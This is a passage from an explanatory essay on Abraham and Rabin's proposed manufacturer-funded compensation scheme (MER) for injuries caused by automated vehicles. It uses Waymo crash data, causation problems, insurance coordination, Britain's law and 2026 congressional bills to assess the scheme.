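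Suppose the collision pushes the HAV onto the sidewalk, where it hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian could probably claim under MER, which generally covers pedestrians whose injuries arise out of an HAV's operation. But Abraham and Rabin set out that rule for pure accidents, and their rules for mixed accidents deal only with people in the two vehicles. They don't say whether the pedestrian could also sue the distracted driver. The exception for suits against outsiders suggests so, but they would prefer to abolish an HAV passenger's suit against the same driver, which suggests otherwise.

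Who pays could also depend on the order of events. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and two riders in the Waymo reported injuries. Under MER, the riders could claim from the Fund, but the pedestrian apparently could not, because the injury came before the Waymo was involved.

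A 2023 crash in San Francisco would be harder to resolve. A human-driven car threw a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which stopped on top of her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Some of her injuries clearly arose out of the HAV's operation, but those from the first impact did not. The Fund would have to either pay for all her injuries or work out which vehicle had caused each one.

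### What driverless taxi crashes suggest

Abraham and Rabin wrote when there was little evidence about crashes between driverless and human-driven vehicles. The best independent comparison so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports companies had sent to federal regulators and kept those serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police.

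From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, based on police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles. Both figures exclude freeways. Sixty of Waymo's 64 crashes involved at least one other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five crashes, might have been in another five, and was not in the remaining 54.

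Waymo's own figures cover more driving. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. It estimated a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, after adjusting for unreported crashes and for where its vehicles drive. Waymo's rate was 82 percent lower, close to the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues found with a different method.

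The remaining crashes differ in type from those of human drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these made up nearly half of its injury crashes.

In most recent serious Waymo crashes, someone else ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more a vehicle or bicycle hit a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the other four, fault was mixed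 or unclear. The review relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

These figures suggest that access to MER would make manufacturers pay for many crashes they do not pay for now. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo (2024) reported 92 percent fewer bodily injury liability claims than for human drivers. Liability claims roughly track fault, but with access to MER, anyone hurt in the 54 crashes that were mainly not Waymo's doing could claim.

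Covering people in CVs might still not make HAVs more expensive to insure than ordinary cars. If average human drivers are at fault in half of their crashes, their liability insurance has to cover about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. The Fund would cover all of an HAV's injury crashes, but at Waymo's rate there would be only 0.67. These rates don't translate directly into costs, because MER would pay people on both sides of a crash and would not cap medical expenses as a liability policy does.

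Safer HAVs would also change the mix of crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of two-vehicle crashes was 64 percent below human drivers'. If every HAV did as well, and vehicles still met at random, mixed accidents would make up about 19 percent of two-vehicle crashes when MER began, rather than 37.5 percent.

Other companies' vehicles may not do as well. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's vehicles to be definite or possible main contributors in 9 of 41 driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. Waymo's vehicles stayed off freeways during the study, and 31 of the 64 were empty when they crashed. Private HAVs would usually carry someone, so the Fund could face more claims per crash.

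The data strengthen the fairness objection about careless drivers, because many of the CV drivers admitted to MER would have driven into an HAV that was doing nothing wrong. The proposed exclusion could remove many of them. Although it is meant for extreme cases, it could apply to one of the most common types of crash. In at least 29 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from behind, which is very close to Abraham and Rabin's own example.

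If the Fund refused to pay whenever someone rear-ended an HAV, manufacturers would have less reason to fix braking that makes such crashes more likely. The engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect could be hit from behind more often without ever being at fault. He is discussing safety statistics rather than compensation, but in both cases a company has less reason to avoid crashes if they are ignored because they are officially someone else's fault. One Waymo in the 78 crashes was hit after stopping for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

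### When a crash arises out of an HAV's operation

The exclusion is part of a wider difficulty with causation. Reviewing the 2018 draft for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, Ellen Bublick argued that an HAV will often be only one of several causes of a crash. Rain, snow and bad road design will still contribute to crashes when no human is driving. Communication between vehicles and with the road will add new causes, such as a failure in a nearby vehicle or the theft of metal from a "smart" road. Scholars would therefore have to explain when to attribute a crash to the HAV rather than to something else. Bublick thought this was a problem for enterprise responsibility in general, not just for HAVs.

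Abraham and Rabin partly answer this question in the published article. If another vehicle's communication system fails, they would still hold an HAV's manufacturer responsible for injuries to the HAV's own occupants. They want to avoid arguments about causation and to encourage manufacturers to design vehicles that can cope with such failures. The same reasoning applies to bad weather, since an HAV can slow down in the rain. The manufacturer would be responsible even if it was not the only or main cause of the injuries.

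That answer works better for accidents involving only HAVs. When two HAVs collide in the snow, the Fund pays no matter which one contributed more to the crash. When an HAV collides with a CV, the CV may be the cause, and its manufacturer pays nothing into the Fund. Whether people in the CV get any money from the Fund can therefore depend on which vehicle is blamed for the crash.

One of the two crashes without contact with the automated vehicle shows how difficult the decision could be. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeway driving took a wrong route onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely. More than two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people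 in the pickup complained of back pain.

The Waymo touched neither vehicle, and the SUV's driver may have been careless. But the crash would probably not have happened if the Waymo had stayed off the freeway. If that was enough to bring the crash under MER, and MER covered CV occupants, the people in the pickup could claim from the Fund. Otherwise, they would have to rely on tort or their own insurance, as in an ordinary collision between two CVs.

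## How the system would fit with car insurance and state no-fault laws

Abraham and Rabin would have existing car insurers collect claims and supporting documents. The MER Fund would decide which claims to pay and supply the money.

### From the crash to the payment

Each HAV owner's auto policy would include a notice of what MER covers and instructions to send claims to the insurer. An injured pedestrian would get the insurer's name from the HAV's owner, as drivers do from each other after a crash today. The insurer would pass the claim to the Fund, which would be a small agency or a division of a cabinet department. The Fund would pay the claim in full, pay part of it or refuse it, and any payment would go back through the insurer. If two HAVs collided and injured a pedestrian, the pedestrian could choose which one to claim against, and its manufacturer could not seek a share of the payment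 from the other manufacturer.

A claimant who disagreed with the Fund could go to an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes over government programs. Each state would have one. The judge would review the facts afresh, using only documents where possible. Either side could then appeal to a federal district court, which could reverse the decision only if it was arbitrary or contrary to law.

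Abraham and Rabin concede that such judges have had trouble in other no-fault programs, where claims have become adversarial. They expect MER to avoid this problem because few claims should require discretionary judgments about eligibility. Their expectation is plausible for pure accidents, but less so for mixed ones if the Fund had to decide which CV drivers to exclude for egregious negligence.

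The model for this arrangement is federal flood insurance. Homeowners usually buy a flood policy through a private insurer, which handles any claim for a commission, while the federal government bears the loss. California does much the same for earthquakes. Under MER, the price of the HAV would include the coverage, so nobody would have to buy a policy, and the coverage would stay with the vehicle when its owner changed. The insurer would earn its commission whether or not the Fund paid in full, so it would gain nothing by discouraging claims.

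The insurer handling a claim might, however, gain by sending the Fund claims that it should pay itself. If an owner's neglect caused the crash, the owner's liability policy would pay, which that insurer would usually have sold. If nobody noticed the neglect, the Fund would pay. The Fund would depend partly on the insurer for evidence of neglect, even though the insurer would lose money if the Fund proved it.

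Flood insurance has had this problem. After Hurricane Katrina, a federal jury found that State Farm had charged the flood program for damage to a Mississippi house when the real cause was wind, which State Farm itself covered. The MER Fund could send its own investigators to serious crashes, but that would use up some of the savings from avoiding lawsuits.

### Who pays into the Fund

The early charges, based on annual market share, would greatly weaken a company's reason to prevent injuries. Suppose the charges add up to what the Fund pays out, and a company has 10 percent of the market. If it prevents a $100,000 claim, its charge falls by $10,000 and its competitors' charges fall by a combined $90,000. Under the later charges, based on the number and size of each company's claims, it would save the full $100,000.

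Abraham and Rabin would wait for adequate data before making the change. But MER would begin only when about 71 million HAVs were on the road, and by then their makers would have years of crash records. Those records would show which vehicles injured more people per mile, though not exactly what MER would have paid. The Fund could probably use them from the start, at least for established models.

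"Market share" would also need a definition, because a company that builds robotaxis and keeps them has no sales to count. Charging companies by vehicles in service would cover that company, and charging by miles driven would more closely match the risk its vehicles create.

Abraham and Rabin suggest that sellers disclose a model's safety record and past MER charges per vehicle to buyers, alongside its fuel economy.

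### What owners would still insure

HAV owners would still need liability insurance, though for much less than today. It would cover injuries caused by neglected maintenance, shoddy repairs or any manual driving the vehicle still allowed. Some HAVs allow no manual driving. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes an application by Zoox, a robotaxi company, to commercially operate vehicles that have no manual controls.

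Owners would also keep insuring the vehicle itself against collision, fire and theft. Homeowners' and renters' policies would cover damaged belongings or a garage that an HAV ran into.

Leaving property damage out of MER would probably be hardest on the owners of old CVs. States generally require drivers to carry liability insurance, but not collision coverage for their own cars. If an HAV wrecked the car of someone with only the required liability policy, MER would not cover the damage. If Congress also ended the manufacturer's tort liability, as Abraham and Rabin would prefer, the car's owner would bear the whole loss unless the HAV's owner had been negligent. Today, when a careless driver wrecks such a car, that driver's insurer pays.

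Some owners would have no insurance. The article puts the share of uninsured drivers at 13 percent in 2015, and the Insurance Research Council estimated 15.4 percent for 2023. If an HAV owner let a policy lapse, MER would still cover anyone injured, because the coverage comes with the vehicle. But the injured person would have no insurer to send the claim to, so the Fund would need to accept some claims directly.

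### Which insurer pays first

Many people hurt by an HAV would also have health insurance, sick leave, disability insurance or workers' compensation. Abraham and Rabin want MER to pay before any of these. If health insurers paid first and MER covered only what was left, manufacturers would avoid much of the cost of the injuries and have much less reason to prevent them. Claimants would also have to pursue several sources, since only MER would pay for lasting pain and suffering.

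In practice, the other insurers would often pay sooner, because hospitals bill them automatically. The insurers would then recover the money from the Fund or from the claimant's MER payment.

Suppose a worker is hurt in an HAV while on the job and has $80,000 in hospital bills and $30,000 in lost wages. Workers' compensation pays the bills and $20,000 of the wages. If we ignore MER's small co-payments, the Fund owes $110,000, of which $100,000 goes to the workers' compensation insurer and $10,000 to the worker. The worker recovers the full loss, and the manufacturers bear all of it through the Fund.

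Insurers already seek reimbursement from tort settlements, but this is harder than it would be under MER. They have to track the lawsuit and ask for their share before the money is gone. Most settlements also pay less than the victim lost, and courts disagree about how much of a partial recovery the insurer should get. MER would normally pay medical costs and wages in full, so the other insurers could recover in full. The auto insurer handling the claim could send them the money. Insurers would still have to deal with partial recoveries only for the largest losses, such as wages above the $1 million cap.

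Abraham and Rabin cite research by the tort scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that auto no-fault cost more than expected partly because it became the primary payer of medical bills. No-fault insurers also did less than health insurers to control those bills. MER would also be the primary payer, with no ceiling on medical costs. The co-payments are meant to restrain spending, and Abraham and Rabin suggest larger ones for patients who go outside an approved network of doctors. They keep the basic co-payments small so that manufacturers still bear nearly all the cost, but a charge of at most about $1,000 will do little to limit a long hospital stay.

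### How MER differs from auto no-fault

Both systems pay without proof of fault, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Auto no-fault | MER |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys the cover | Vehicle owners | Manufacturers, who pass the cost on in the vehicle's price |
| Who has a reason to prevent crashes | Drivers, if premiums reflect their records | Manufacturers, especially once charges reflect their own claims |
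| What it pays | Medical costs and lost wages, up to limits that vary by state | Medical costs without a ceiling, wages up to a cap, and set sums for lasting injuries |
| When a victim may sue | When the losses pass the tort threshold | Only under the exceptions, such as punitive damages |

Michigan used to require every driver to buy unlimited no-fault medical coverage, but a 2019 law has let drivers choose lower limits since July 2020. MER would give people hurt by HAVs there the unlimited coverage that many drivers no longer buy.

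Abraham and Rabin considered making HAV owners buy first-party insurance, as no-fault states do now, and rejected it. A careful driver can earn a lower premium, but an HAV's owner has no control over how it drives. Higher premiums could still discourage people from buying the more dangerous models, but only if buyers got insurance quotes for each model and let the difference affect their choice. The manufacturer would then have to work out how many sales it had lost because of premiums and change its designs accordingly. Abraham and Rabin think charging the manufacturer is much simpler.

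Their argument is strong for a family choosing one car but weaker for a company buying thousands of HAVs, which would surely compare insurance costs and press the manufacturer for a better price or a safer vehicle.

If Congress let people in an HAV sue a negligent CV driver for unpaid losses, using up the MER benefits would work like crossing a tort threshold. For lost wages, that threshold would be $1 million, far higher than in existing no-fault states. Hawaii's, for example, is $5,000 in medical costs or lost income. A low dollar threshold can tempt victims to run up medical bills to qualify to sue. Under MER, extra medical bills would not help them do so, because the Fund would pay those bills.

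RAND estimates transaction costs at 33 percent under tort and 26 percent under true no-fault. If these are shares of total spending, victims would receive $67 of every $100 under tort and $74 under no-fault, or about 10 percent more. Abraham and Rabin cite older studies with higher figures for tort. A 1987 study found that the two sides' legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on auto cases, and a 1970 study found that transaction costs took 56 cents of every premium dollar. Because these studies measure different things, the 30-point gap between the 1970 figure and RAND's 26 percent doesn't show how much no-fault would save.

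### If companies own the vehicles

Much of this plan assumes that people will own their HAVs. In *Commuting to Mars*, Calo instead expects manufacturers or cities to own fleets of them. He cites the plan's exclusion of property damage as an example of the faulty assumption, because the exclusion relies on owners buying conventional auto insurance. He thinks the distinctions between manufacturer, owner and consumer may disappear, and that a technology company running its own vehicles has different incentives from a carmaker that sells them.

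Abraham and Rabin argue that it makes no difference whether fleet owners or individuals own the vehicles. A fleet owner could buy property insurance or cover its own losses, just as an individual decides whether to insure a car. They also see no reason why a technology company should respond to liability differently than a carmaker would. If Google or Uber were more responsible for the vehicles than Ford or Toyota, then Google or Uber could pay into the Fund. They think it would be fairly easy to tell which company had the dominant role.

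Calo has been right about ownership so far. Farrah describes today's automated vehicles as ride-hailing, trucking and delivery fleets, and Waymo does not sell its robotaxis. Abraham and Rabin are right that fleet ownership does not undermine the reason for charging manufacturers. That reason applies even more clearly to a company that both designs and runs its vehicles, because it controls nearly everything about how they drive.

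Abraham and Rabin chose the owner's insurer as the intermediary for claims because owners already know their insurer, and Abraham and Rabin expected most other passengers to be the owner's family. Robotaxi passengers usually have no relationship with the company's insurer, so the arrangement loses its main advantage for them.

A robotaxi company may not have an outside insurer. Before a company can operate driverless vehicles in California, it must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and it may do so through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. If a self-insured company handled MER claims, it would be preparing claims that could raise its own charges. An independent administrator, or direct filing with the Fund, would avoid that conflict of interest.

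Fleets also make the exception for poor maintenance more important. If the manufacturer and the fleet owner are separate companies, they can agree in advance which of them will pay for an injury. In *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), a summary of their plan, Abraham and Rabin recommend such contracts for ride-sharing companies. The contract would not determine where an injured passenger should file a claim.

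### Britain's alternative

Britain gives car insurers a larger role. Under its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer also pays for some property damage, but not damage to the automated vehicle itself. The payment can be lower if the injured person was partly at fault.

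The British law meets one of MER's main aims without a new fund, because the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. But an insurer that wants its money back from the manufacturer may still have to prove a defect, and if it fails, the cost stays with the insurer and its policyholders. MER would avoid disputes over defects and put the cost on manufacturers in every covered case.

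The insurance rules took effect in April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles the government has recognized as self-driving. Parliament passed a fuller licensing system in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In June 2025 the government said it would allow commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

### One federal rule

MER would need an act of Congress that overrode inconsistent state statutes and court-made law. Otherwise, Abraham and Rabin argue, some states would adopt MER, others would keep negligence or no-fault, and the benefits would vary even among the states that chose MER. Manufacturers sell the same vehicles nationwide, and Abraham and Rabin say unpredictable differences among the states contribute as much to manufacturers' complaints as the amount of liability does. The differences are already growing; Utah's legislature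 passed a bill on product liability for automated driving systems, *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026).

The federal rule would leave other crashes to state law. If a CV hit another CV or a cyclist, state tort law would apply, along with the state's no-fault law if it had one. A household with one CV and one HAV would therefore be subject to both systems.

Rabin and Abraham do not say how MER would combine with the no-fault benefits a CV driver already has. They do not list no-fault insurers among the insurers that would rank behind MER, but they give a general right of reimbursement to any other source that pays a victim's losses. The answer also depends on which of the three options Congress chose for people in CVs.

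If CV drivers had access to MER, the reimbursement rule would probably apply. For example, the distracted CV driver with $120,000 in medical costs and lost wages might have a no-fault policy that pays up to $50,000, the basic amount in New York. The no-fault insurer would pay $50,000 soon after the crash. The Fund would then owe about $120,000, of which $50,000 would go back to the insurer. CV drivers would still need no-fault coverage, because if the Fund refused the claim on the ground that the driver's negligence was too serious, the $50,000 might be all the driver got.

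If Congress kept tort law for people in CVs, the state's no-fault law would presumably continue to apply to them. If Congress also required CV owners to buy special cover for crashes with HAVs, that cover would overlap with the no-fault policy, and the law would have to specify which paid first.

HAV owners in no-fault states could pay twice, because state law would still require them to buy no-fault coverage even though the price of their vehicle would already include the cost of MER. The no-fault policy might still protect them when they rode in a friend's CV, but it should cost much less. Congress would have to decide whether a state's requirement to buy it was "inconsistent" with MER.

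### The bills in Congress

None of the main federal bills on automated vehicles in 2026 would create anything like MER. The broadest, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. States could not ban the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer had a safety case. The bill as introduced in February leaves insurance to the states and says that compliance with its main requirements "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so both tort and no-fault would survive.

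A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 that month to advance a draft. Debbie Dingell, the Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) reported in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the parties had still not agreed on the bill in June. By then, a different House committee had voted 62 to 2 to approve a transportation bill with federal safety rules for automated trucks and buses.

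Other proposals would cut back tort law. The *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, which two senators introduced in August alongside a matching House bill, would bar suits claiming that a manufacturer should have done more than federal safety standards require. It covers all motor vehicles. Under existing law, meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026), a House proposal from May, would change this with a small edit, replacing "does not exempt" with "exempts" and limiting the exemption to a failure to exceed the standard. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, says that similar language went into the House transportation bill.

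Under such a law, a victim could no longer argue that a car's roof should have been stronger than the federal standard requires. The effect on HAVs is less certain, because federal standards cover little of what driving software does. In June, regulators proposed changing the brake standard to accommodate vehicles that no human can drive. Covington notes that the standard would still not address whether the software brakes at the right moment. Courts would have to decide whether meeting the standard protected a manufacturer from a suit over software that braked too late.

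Both MER and these proposals would take away some victims' right to sue, but MER would compensate those victims. Abraham and Rabin expected lawsuits to create pressure for safer CVs before MER began, and the proposals would weaken that pressure. Another House proposal, the *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (2026), would limit punitive damages, which MER would leave to state law.

Congress had apparently not settled the transportation bill by mid-November, when Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* on efforts to make House Democrats abandon it.
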